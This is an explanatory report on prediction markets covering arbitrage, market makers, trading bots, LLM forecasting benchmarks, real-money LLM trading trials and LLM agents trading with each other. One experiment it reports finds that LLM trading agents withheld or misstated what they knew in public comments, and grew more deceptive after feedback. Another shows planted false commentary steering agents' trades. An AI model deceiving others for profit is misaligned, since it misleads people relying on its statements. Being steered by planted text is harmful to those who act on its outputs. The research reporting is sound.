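| "Yes" on every possible outcome cost less than $1 in total | Bought every "yes" | $11.1 million |
| "Yes" on every possible outcome cost more than $1 in total | Bought every "no" | $17.3 million |
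| Same | Sold every "yes" | $0.6 million |
| Two related markets contradicted each other | Bought contracts in both | $0.1 million |

The most profitable and least obvious method is to buy "no" on every outcome. Suppose three candidates are running and "yes" costs 50, 35 and 20 cents, for a total of $1.05. If "no" costs 50, 65 and 80 cents, buying all three "no" contracts costs $1.95. Exactly two candidates will lose, so the contracts pay $2. The 5-cent profit comes from people who each slightly overestimated a different candidate's chances.

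Traders earned very little from contradictions between separate markets, possibly because these are harder to find. Such a contradiction could arise between a market on which party will win a state and another on the margin of victory. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections, and it flagged 1,576 as logically connected. Only 13 pairs remained after further checks by program and by hand, and traders had exploited five of them. The language model was a fairly small open one, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

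Some of the $39.6 million came from trades that carried risk. Traders on an order book have to buy each contract separately, and Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases within about an hour of each other as one arbitrage attempt. Someone who bought "yes" at 10 a.m. and "no" at 10:40, after the price had moved, may have been lucky. Still, the busiest accounts look like programs. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction, and the top ten together made about a fifth of the total.

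### Who pays the makers on Kalshi

Market-making theory predicts that market makers will charge more, or leave, where many traders are better informed than they are. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* with 41.6 million Kalshi trades, covering the exchange's history up to March 2026. They compared markets about one company or person, where somebody may well know the answer, with markets on broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500.

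Trades moved prices more in the markets about one company or person, as they should if more of the traders are informed. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider, and makers earned more than twice as much per contract, 1.91 cents compared with 0.82. They won 63.4% of those contracts, making an average of 16.3 cents when they won and losing an average of 23.1 cents when they didn't.

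Makers' profits come from optimistic takers. In those markets, 61% of the contracts that takers bought were "yes", and at every price level they paid more for "yes" than it turned out to be worth. Makers took the other side and typically held it until the contract paid out. In a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, makers lost money to people who bought "no" after reportedly hearing through his family that he wouldn't go. But other people bought 518,000 "yes" contracts, and the makers ended up $29,274 ahead.

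Posting offers isn't enough to make a profit, however. In Bürgi, Deng and Whelan's 2026 study of Kalshi, which uses prices up to April 2025, takers lost 31.5% of what they paid on the average contract, and makers lost 9.6%. Both averages can be negative, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because they count every contract equally, whatever its price. If a 5-cent "yes" wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose an average of two cents, or 40% of their money. Buyers of the 95-cent "no" gain the same two cents, but that is only 2.1% of their larger stake. The two returns average about minus 19%.

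Contracts costing 10 cents or less were the worst buy on Kalshi, losing over 60% on average. Makers, the traders who post offers for others to accept, did well mainly when they bought contracts at 50 cents or more, which returned 2.6%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket buyers also lost money on contracts under 10 cents, even when they had posted the offer themselves. They lost about 19 cents per dollar overall, but the estimate is imprecise, and it becomes a small gain when related contracts are grouped into events and each event counts equally.

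*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymous account data from Kalshi's 2024 election markets, which Kalshi provided and public records lack. Users with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of all users but made 78.7% of the volume, and they earned 1.5%. Users who traded only once lost 55.9%. More than 5,000 trades in 33 days is at least 150 a day, so many of those accounts were probably automated, though Crane and Strumpf don't classify them. The returns depend heavily on a single result. One-time bettors put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and would have done much better if she had won.

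### Do bots pick off people's offers?

Some trading bots make their money from stale quotes. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes one that traded 15-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices. When the price moved on a big exchange such as Binance, the bot bought on Polymarket before the odds there adjusted.

Most of the money, though, seems to go from traders who accept offers to traders who post them. Akey and colleagues found that successful Polymarket traders post offers at prices that look good once the outcome is known, while unsuccessful ones accept offers. In 1.2 billion trade records, Qin and Yang (2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*) found that the top 1% of makers (accounts that post offers), about 12,000 accounts, did 84.1% of the makers' volume. Few people could post that many offers by hand, so the typical loser is probably someone who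 opens the app a few days before the event, sees a price that already reflects the news, and accepts a program's offer.

Large accounts also dominate among takers. The top 1% of takers accounted for 69.7% of taker volume, so a lot of the trading is probably between programs. Bartlett and O'Hara cite Kalshi's statement that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids on the exchange, with the rest coming from over 2,000 smaller makers, including some individuals. Small makers can run programs too, but the tendency for makers to be programs and takers to be humans has many exceptions.

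Averages also hide the person who leaves an offer standing overnight and loses $106 when a court ruling comes out at 3 a.m. Her loss barely changes the total for makers, which a few thousand professional accounts dominate. If it happens to her twice, she may stop posting offers and no longer appear among the makers. The trading records are good evidence that people lose mostly by accepting poor prices, but they don't show how many people would post offers if there were no fast bots.

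### Telling a bot from a person

Polymarket doesn't require traders to disclose that an account is automated, so researchers and analytics sites guess from its behavior. 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* counts an account as a bot only if its trades are frequent, regularly spaced, precise and large in scale, because a very active person might trade often at irregular times, and someone using an alert might trade at regular intervals in a single market. The site classifies borderline accounts as human, so it expects its bot count to be too low.

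This method can also make bots look more profitable than they are. A bot that loses its owner's $500 in a week stops trading before it meets the test for scale or reaches the site's minimum of ten markets. Other studies that identify bots by heavy trading may have the same problem. If so, a finding that bots made $133 million would partly reflect that losing bots stop trading before they can be counted.

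An LLM forecaster is particularly hard to detect. One that reads the news each morning and places two bets looks like a careful person, while a market-making program that posts thousands of offers looks like a bot, whether or not a language model helps set its prices. So the "bots" in these studies are mostly execution bots, and some of the successful "humans" may be language models. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people are trading, because one person can run several accounts and several people can share one.

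The studies also don't cover the effects of the most recent models on these markets. Gomez-Cram and colleagues' sample ends in December 2025, and the Kalshi and Polymarket trades in the other studies end no later than April 2026.

### What a sponsor can infer

The machines wouldn't make profits of the same size in a sponsor-funded market. Kalshi pays rewards for posting offers, but Bartlett and O'Hara consider them negligible compared with what optimistic takers overpay. An obscure policy question probably attracts few such takers, so a maker who profits on the Super Bowl despite the insiders might lose money on a question where the freight broker is one of only five traders.

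AI trading agents would also earn money differently if the sponsor used an LMSR. They could not profit by posting offers to late buyers, because every offer would come from the LMSR formula.

An LMSR also ties profit more closely to accuracy. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu (2026) notes that the classic guarantee that better forecasts earn a profit depends on the automated market maker. Gu also shows how traders can profit without being more accurate than the price. Even in an LMSR, though, a trader may be more accurate only because they read a press release first.

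Arbitrage could cost the sponsor money. Suppose a sponsor runs two separate LMSR markets on whether export rules will tighten, one by June and one by December. If the June market stands at 60% and the December market at 50%, a program can buy "no" on June for about 40 cents and "yes" on December for about 50. At least one of them must pay a dollar, so the program makes at least about 10 cents. On Polymarket that profit would come from other traders, but here it comes out of the subsidy. A single LMSR covering both dates would prevent this arbitrage.

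The finding most likely to carry over is that a small minority of traders makes prices accurate, since it appeared both on Almanis, where a sponsor provided money, and on Polymarket, where none did. Some direct evidence also suggests that sponsors of small markets should prefer an LMSR. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared an LMSR with an order book, using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The LMSR was more accurate, most clearly when a question had attracted few traders or had only just opened. The study predates LLM forecasters, so it doesn't show how the two designs compare when LLMs are trading.

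These studies apply much more closely to a sponsor who adds to the rewards on an order book. A few accounts already post most of the offers on Polymarket, so they would probably collect most of the sponsor's money too, unless they avoid the sponsor's question.

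## How well language models forecast and trade

Researchers can't tell from trading records how many of Polymarket's winners are language models, but they can test the models directly. To make money by forecasting, a model has to base its forecasts on more than how often similar questions end in "yes". The forecasts also have to include information the price doesn't already reflect, and that information has to be worth more than the cost of trading.

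Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and a model correctly estimates from its research that the contract is worth 52. If the cheapest offer is 52 cents and the exchange charges a one-cent fee, buying the contract still loses a cent on average.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

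The easiest standard to beat is the base rate, the share of all questions that end in "yes". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without news or search tools. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from the second half of that year scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better, compared with about 0.216 for answering every question with the base rate. Newer versions did no better than older ones, and a small open model, Qwen 7B, did worse than the base rate. The training data for three of the four Claude models ran past the start of the test period, so it may have included some of the answers.

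### Against the best human forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, on which expert forecasters beat the best language model. The gap has since closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute, which runs the benchmark, found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and the top system, which came from the company Cassi AI. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

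Half of ForecastBench's questions concern data such as share prices and economic statistics, where a program has an advantage because it can look up many numbers. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on those questions too.

The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

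Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a $50,000 tournament for bots, held every four months, in which professional forecasters answer some of the questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, separately combines those of ten professionals, and gives the bot team a score that is zero if the two teams are equally accurate.

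In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.0, a clear win for the professionals. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 over 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

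A bot's language model may matter less than the system its developer builds around it. In the spring season, Metaculus also ran 65 of its own bots with the same simple prompt. The best used GPT-5.1 and a news search service, followed by bots using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all of which are now old models. None of the 65 reached the tournament's top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, though Metaculus doesn't claim to know which part of the system explains its win.

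Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on August 20, 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places around that time. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents.

### How a less accurate forecast can improve a price

An AI can match good human forecasters and still fail to beat a market, because the price may combine information from many of them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster* with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research a question separately, each choosing its own searches. A supervising copy then looks for disagreements among the ten, such as over how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to settle them.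 The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is confident in it, and otherwise averages the ten original forecasts.

The last step moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to produce forecasts that are too close to 50%. A model might output 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. The system multiplies the log of the odds by the square root of three, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%.

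On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference too small to show which was better. Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from 322 prediction-market contracts on politics, economics and technology that resolved in spring 2025. The system forecast each contract on five dates and scored 0.126, while the market price scored 0.111.

Although the AI was less accurate than the price, mixing the two produced a better forecast than either. Suppose two events both happen, after the market gave them 80% and 50% and an AI gave them 40% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.145 and the AI's is 0.200. A mix with one third of the weight on the AI gives 67% and 60%, and scores 0.136. The mix does better because the AI, though worse overall, was more accurate on the event that the market had most underrated.

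Alur and colleagues used a regression to find the mix of the AI's forecast and the market price that gives the lowest Brier score. The mix is w times the AI's forecast plus (1−w) times the price, with w between zero and one. The best w was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. To check that the mix worked on new data, they left out each forecast in turn, fitted w on the rest and tested the mix on the one left out. Its Brier score was 0.106.

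The best weight follows from three numbers:

w = (B_market − C) / (B_AI + B_market − 2C)

The two B's are the Brier scores. C is the average product of the AI's error and the market's error, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. The AI's forecast should get some weight whenever C is smaller than the market's Brier score, even if the AI's Brier score is much worse. In this test C is about 0.096, which implies that the AI and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, so the system clearly wasn't copying the price.

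A weight of one third doesn't mean that the AI had a third of the information. If market prices were too extreme, for example, mixing in any cautious forecast would improve them, even one made without looking at the question. The regression also can't show whether the AI's contribution came from private research or from reading the news sooner. Alur and colleagues called a market liquid if at least 5,000 contracts had traded, which could amount to less than $5,000, so some of these prices may have been easy to improve.

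Another risk of testing a model on past events is that its searches can return articles written after the answer came out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research at Metaculus, gives this as one reason to doubt claims of parity with superforecasters. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, but changing the forecasts most likely to be affected to 50% hardly changed the ForecastBench score. They also ran a live test in August 2025, before the answers were known. Over the 64 contracts that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time.

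A trader can use the best weight to decide how far to move a price. Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 is at 80%, an AI estimates 50%, and the AI's estimate deserves a third of the weight, so the best estimate is 70%. Moving the price to 70% earns $2.80 on average, while moving it to the AI's estimate of 50% loses $5.40 on average. On an order book, the same AI gains an average of three cents per contract when it disagrees with the price by nine cents. If trading costs three cents per contract, the AI should ignore disagreements smaller than nine cents.

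### Showing the model the price

In practice a trading agent can see the price before it forecasts, and seeing it changes the forecast a lot. Alur and colleagues tested this effect on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets.

| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone, without a model | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
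| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price made the model without search more accurate, but copying the price would have been better. The model with search was more accurate than the price. Part of its advantage may come from newer information, because ForecastBench's prices are ten days old when forecasts are due, and a model that searches could find news from those ten days.

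A fair comparison therefore has to use a price from the same date as the model's information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which the final market price reflects news that a model without search could not have seen. It compares the model with the last price before the model's training data ended.

On these 76 questions, the best mix put 87% of the weight on the AI's forecast and 14% on the price (the figures are rounded). The small weight on the price doesn't show that the price was useless, because the AI's forecast probably already contained most of what the price could add. The AI's score in that calculation, 0.075, matches the score of the version that had seen the price.

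How a model uses the market price may depend on its instructions. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested forecasts of whether particular words would come up on companies' earnings calls. The forecasts were better calibrated when the model was asked to treat the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate, meaning that events given, say, a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Mixing the model's forecast with the price improved predictions further.

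### Testing for information beyond the price

A model can score well on market questions by copying the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, compares ForecastBench runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. Converted to Brier scores, the typical result was about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price, as happened with the model without search in Alur and colleagues' test.

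Dominus then compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After allowing for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. The comparison was demanding because it used the price on the day forecasts were due rather than the older price in the prompt. But on the published leaderboard, about three quarters of entries did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

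Two entries looked better than the rest. Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so these results are less likely to be lucky finds from a search through 527 entries. But the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

Subtracting the market's score from each model's score doesn't solve the copying problem. If every model answers the same questions, the same number comes off each score and the ranking stays the same, so the model that copies the price best can still come first. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) instead predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and measures how much more probability the second prediction gives to what happened. A forecast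 that only copies the price adds nothing. Adding even a random number to the price slightly improves the fit on the questions used for fitting, so Vaticinus corrects for this and also checks the result on questions left out of the fit.

Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench up to May 2026, leading models added about 0.001 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to the price, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the only round with published human forecasts, so the test can detect a useful contribution. That round included 23 superforecasters and 56 questions, too few for a precise comparison with the models.

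Vaticinus, which also builds forecasting systems, tested mostly standard models with simple prompts. Outside developers' systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but the evidence for this was fragile. The AIA Forecaster relied heavily on search, so the two results are compatible. Alur and colleagues describe another benchmark, Prophet Arena, that also draws questions from prediction markets but gives every model the same news sources. Using the same sources makes it a cleaner test of reasoning but a poorer guide to what a trading agent with its own search tools could earn.

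Skilled human forecasters may still notice things that a busy market misses. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the November 2026 elections, superforecasters' predictions for 16 Senate races scored 0.086 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101, where lower is better. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would score better whatever its result. The two favored different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. This is modest evidence because sixteen races on one night can easily share the same polling error, and it comes from the company selling the forecasts.

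### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models, which their developers have since replaced, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok 4. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a record of its own results. It could search the web, keep notes and trade contracts from a list of 29 series, but could put no more than 15% of its account in any one market.

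All six models lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The other version of Grok was up 15.5% in early February, but then several related bets went against it at once and it lost 9% of its account in an afternoon. It finished down 20.0%.

The experiment mostly tested weather forecasting. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of the positions held until the market settled were on the weather. A language model with basic web search can probably do little to improve a price set by traders with specialist data.

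The models also incurred high trading costs. They could accept other traders' offers but couldn't post their own, and Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often two to five cents. The models closed most positions before the contract paid out, which meant paying for a second trade.

Prediction Arena shows that a general-purpose model with simple tools could lose real money quickly, even when instructed to trade only if it expected a profit. It can't show how much of the loss came from bad forecasts and how much from trading costs, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the models' stated probabilities with the prices. A program that traded at random would probably have lost money too, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The ranking is also weak evidence of which model was best, because each model had only one account and the bets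 tended to win or lose together.

The same models also traded on Polymarket with real money from February 9 to March 9 and lost only 1.1% on average, compared with the 22.6% average loss that Zhang and colleagues report for Kalshi over the same four weeks. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the account balances they report imply an average Kalshi loss of only about 11% over the last 23 days of that period. On Polymarket, the models could choose from the whole exchange, which may have helped them find better bets. But one made no trades and the others made between 18 and 155, and an account that holds mostly cash can't lose much.

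Some anecdotal results are much better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the claim, and it may be true, but founders whose bots lose money have little reason to mention them. A profit like that could also come from fast trading or arbitrage rather than accurate forecasting.

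### What these forecasts would earn from a sponsor

None of these tests took place in a subsidized market, so an AI's likely winnings there have to be inferred. A rough estimate is possible for the LMSR because a trade's average reward is b times the information it adds. Vaticinus measured that information in nats. If b is 100, a standard model that adds 0.001 nats would earn about 10 cents per question, and a superforecaster who adds 0.09 nats would earn about $9.

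Brier scores convert to profit less exactly. For small corrections to a price near 50%, the average profit is about 2b times the improvement in the Brier score. The same improvement is worth more when the price is near $0 or $1. The AIA Forecaster's mix improved on the market by about 0.005, which would be worth about $1 per question. Cassi's advantage of 0.022 would be worth about $4, if it is real and no other AI trades first. An AI that spends $2 per question on research would therefore profit with Cassi's advantage, but would profit with the AIA Forecaster's only if the sponsor set b higher.

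These estimates assume a price that already reflects what other people know. A new market on an obscure question has no such price, so an AI can earn money there even if it couldn't beat an established market. In Li and colleagues' test, the Claude models improved on the base rate by about 0.03 without searching the web. If their probabilities were well calibrated, the models would earn roughly $7 per question from a sponsor who opened every market at the base rate with b set to 100.

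## What happens when AI agents trade only with each other

A subsidized market on an obscure question may attract only AI agents, because a reward of a few dollars can cover the cost of running a program but is too little to compensate a person for an evening's work. The sponsor then needs to know whether trading combines the agents' information or produces a price no better than one agent's forecast.

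### What trading should reveal

Suppose the export rules will tighten only if the ministry has finished its draft, a parliamentary committee supports it and the treasury agrees to pay for enforcement. The three conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, so the market opens at 1/8. Three traders each know about one condition.

The trader who knows that the draft is finished moves the price to 1/4. The committee expert sees the price rise instead of falling to zero and infers that the draft is finished. She knows that the committee is in favor, so she moves the price to 1/2. The treasury expert knows that the treasury has refused and moves the price to zero.

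With b at 100, the draft expert loses 15.4, the committee expert loses 40.5 and the treasury expert makes 69.3, so the sponsor pays 13.4. The draft and committee experts reasoned perfectly and, when they traded, could expect average profits of 5.8 and 14.4 respectively. But the treasury expert makes 69.3 whatever the treasury decides, so all three would like to trade last.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proved that if a contract is "separable", its price in every equilibrium eventually approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information, even though traders can wait or bluff. The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees only the trades and updates her beliefs after each one. Her beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, separability implies that some trader could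 keep making a profit by moving the price, and a profit-maximizing trader would take that opportunity.

A contract is non-separable if, under some starting belief, every trader expects the same value whatever she has privately learned, although the true value is still uncertain. For example, a contract might pay if the committee and the treasury take the same position, for or against. The committee expert still sees a 50% chance that the treasury agrees, and the treasury expert sees the same chance that the committee does. Neither has a reason to move the price from 50%, even though together they know whether the contract pays.

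This failure occurs only when the probabilities balance exactly. If each body had a 60% chance of being in favor, the committee expert would estimate 60% after learning of its support and 40% after learning of its opposition, so her trade would reveal what she knew. A contract that pays in only one combination of circumstances, like the one on export rules, is always separable. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) found that separability also determines whether the price is guaranteed to reach the right value when traders consider only the profit on their next trade. If the contract is separable, the price reaches that value in a finite number of rounds.

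These results assume that traders infer everything they can from each other's trades. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that Ostrovsky's theorem also assumes traders already have their information. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether anyone would pay to find out what the treasury had decided.

### Three language models in one market

Galanis tested whether language models can make these inferences. Three agents, each with £1,000, took turns trading in an LMSR market with b at 100, in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. They traded on whether a company's profit would exceed £1 million, which depended on yes-or-no facts about its sales in three countries. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents didn't have to calculate this from the LMSR formula.

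Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Another 576 markets in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the contracts were separable, so perfect reasoners would have reached the right answer at every level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | When the contract pays | What the agents know | Median probability on the right answer, January | Markets within 10 points of the right answer, four most capable January teams | Same, April models |
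|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are "yes" | One fact each, all "yes" | Nearly 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are "yes" | One fact each, the last "no" | Nearly 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are "yes" | One fact each, all "yes" | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are "yes" | Two facts each, all "yes" | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The medium and hard markets use the same contract as the export example. In the medium market, the last agent holds a "no", so it knows the answer without reasoning about the other agents. In the hard market, the last agent holds a "yes" and has to infer from the earlier trades that the other two agents also hold a "yes".

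In the very hard market, each agent can see the results for the other two agents' countries but not its own. All three results are "yes", so the correct price is zero, but each agent initially puts the chance at 50%. The first agent to trade would have moved the price to zero if it had seen two "no" results. It leaves the price at 50%, so the other agents can infer that at least one of the results it saw is "yes". If the result for the last agent's country were "no", the second agent would now know that its own country's result was "yes", and would move the price to zero or one. It also leaves the price at 50%. From these two unchanged prices, the last agent can infer that its own country's result is "yes", and it should move the price to zero.

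This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked separately, but Galanis found no sign in their notes that any of them recognized it in the market.

The median squared error in the January wave was only 0.007, but some markets did so badly that the average was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a price of 50% in every market would have scored. In the very hard markets, the share of final prices within ten points of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% in January to 10.4% in April, while the share near 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The newer models had mostly replaced confident mistakes with prices near 50%, which provide no information but are better for a sponsor who might act on them. Stronger models released since April may do better.

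People also find it hard to reason about what others know. Galanis cites laboratory experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of this reasoning. Galanis also cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of the human traders' private information.

### What didn't help, and who made money

The agents could post public comments in half of the markets. Honest comments would have settled every question immediately, since the three agents' combined information always gave the answer. But allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. The agents' public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes, and they withheld or misstated what they knew more often in the harder markets. An agent that profits from its information has a reason to keep it private. A sponsor who controlled all three agents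 could have put their information into one prompt instead.

More rounds of trading didn't help either, nor did telling agents to plan for profits over the whole market. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the agents a summary of what had and hadn't worked in the earlier ones. Accuracy didn't improve, and the agents became more deceptive in their comments. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average benefit from comments, but in the hard markets it could have missed a benefit from the instruction to plan ahead.

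More capable agents made more money, particularly against weaker ones. Galanis measured capability with an index on which the January models scored between 7 and 46. With the group's average held fixed, each extra point on an agent's own score was associated with about £14 more profit, while each extra point on the group's average was associated with £11 less. These estimates imply that if all three agents improved by a point, each would make about £3 more. That money comes from the market maker, which pays more when the final price is more accurate.

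The average agent lost £46, so the market maker gained about £138 per market. Perfect reasoners would have made an average of £25 each at the market maker's expense. A sponsor of these markets would have made money but received poor forecasts. Owners who were losing real money would presumably withdraw their agents, or at least replace the models.

### Ten agents that count as fewer than two

Galanis gave each agent different information. In practice, many AI agents will read the same documents, using similar models, and make similar mistakes. The cost of this is easiest to calculate for a simple average of forecasts. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

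n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If a single forecast is typically off by 15 points, the average of ten independent ones is off by about 5 points, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is off by about 11. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two.

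*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied LMSR markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded only with each other. The agents chose between a true and a false answer to general-knowledge questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Markets with 40 agents did no better than markets with five.

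Mixing different companies' models helped somewhat. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers raters prefer. They compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the more varied mistakes of the earlier version's copies aren't enough reason for a sponsor to prefer it.

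The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for agents that do their own research. Its agents had no evidence of their own to trade on. Its questions also come from a test built around popular misconceptions, which different models could easily have learned from the same web pages. Finally, the formula describes an average rather than a market price, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge.

Li and colleagues tested models on real events, also without web searches. On Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025, the squared errors of pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.62. It averaged 0.75 between Claude models and 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. On questions that resolved before 2025, some of which the models may have remembered from training, the overall average was 0.42. Li and colleagues suggest that models fall back on similar cautious forecasts when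 an event is new to them.

These correlations can't be used in the formula because they are between squared errors, and the formula uses the correlation between the errors themselves. Some of the correlation also comes from chance that no forecaster could have predicted. If an event had an 80% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters would both say 80% and be off by the same amount whatever happened, so their errors would be perfectly correlated. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as strong confirmation of the first model's forecast.

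Duplicate agents don't increase what an LMSR sponsor pays. The greater risk is that forty accounts running the same agent leave the price at 80% and the sponsor assumes that forty analysts have checked it independently.

### When more AI traders make prices worse

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As they replaced more of the noise traders with copies of one language model, the price stayed closer to the true value. With no noise traders left, the average gap was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap because it traded most cautiously.

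Each agent received an estimate of the true value with some error in it, which made its job easy. The simulation shows that language models will trade on a good estimate and that they improve prices more than random traders do. It did not test whether they would find such an estimate themselves, which is what a sponsor pays for.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the language models still made the price more accurate. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one, adding more language models made the price less accurate. In a market of only language models, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward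 the true value, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary.

Showing agents eight unanimous false comments in every round is an extreme test, and comments that tell agents how to trade are close to an attack on their instructions. But a milder version could happen on a question with few sources. For example, every agent that searches for export rules may read the same false news article if it is the top result.

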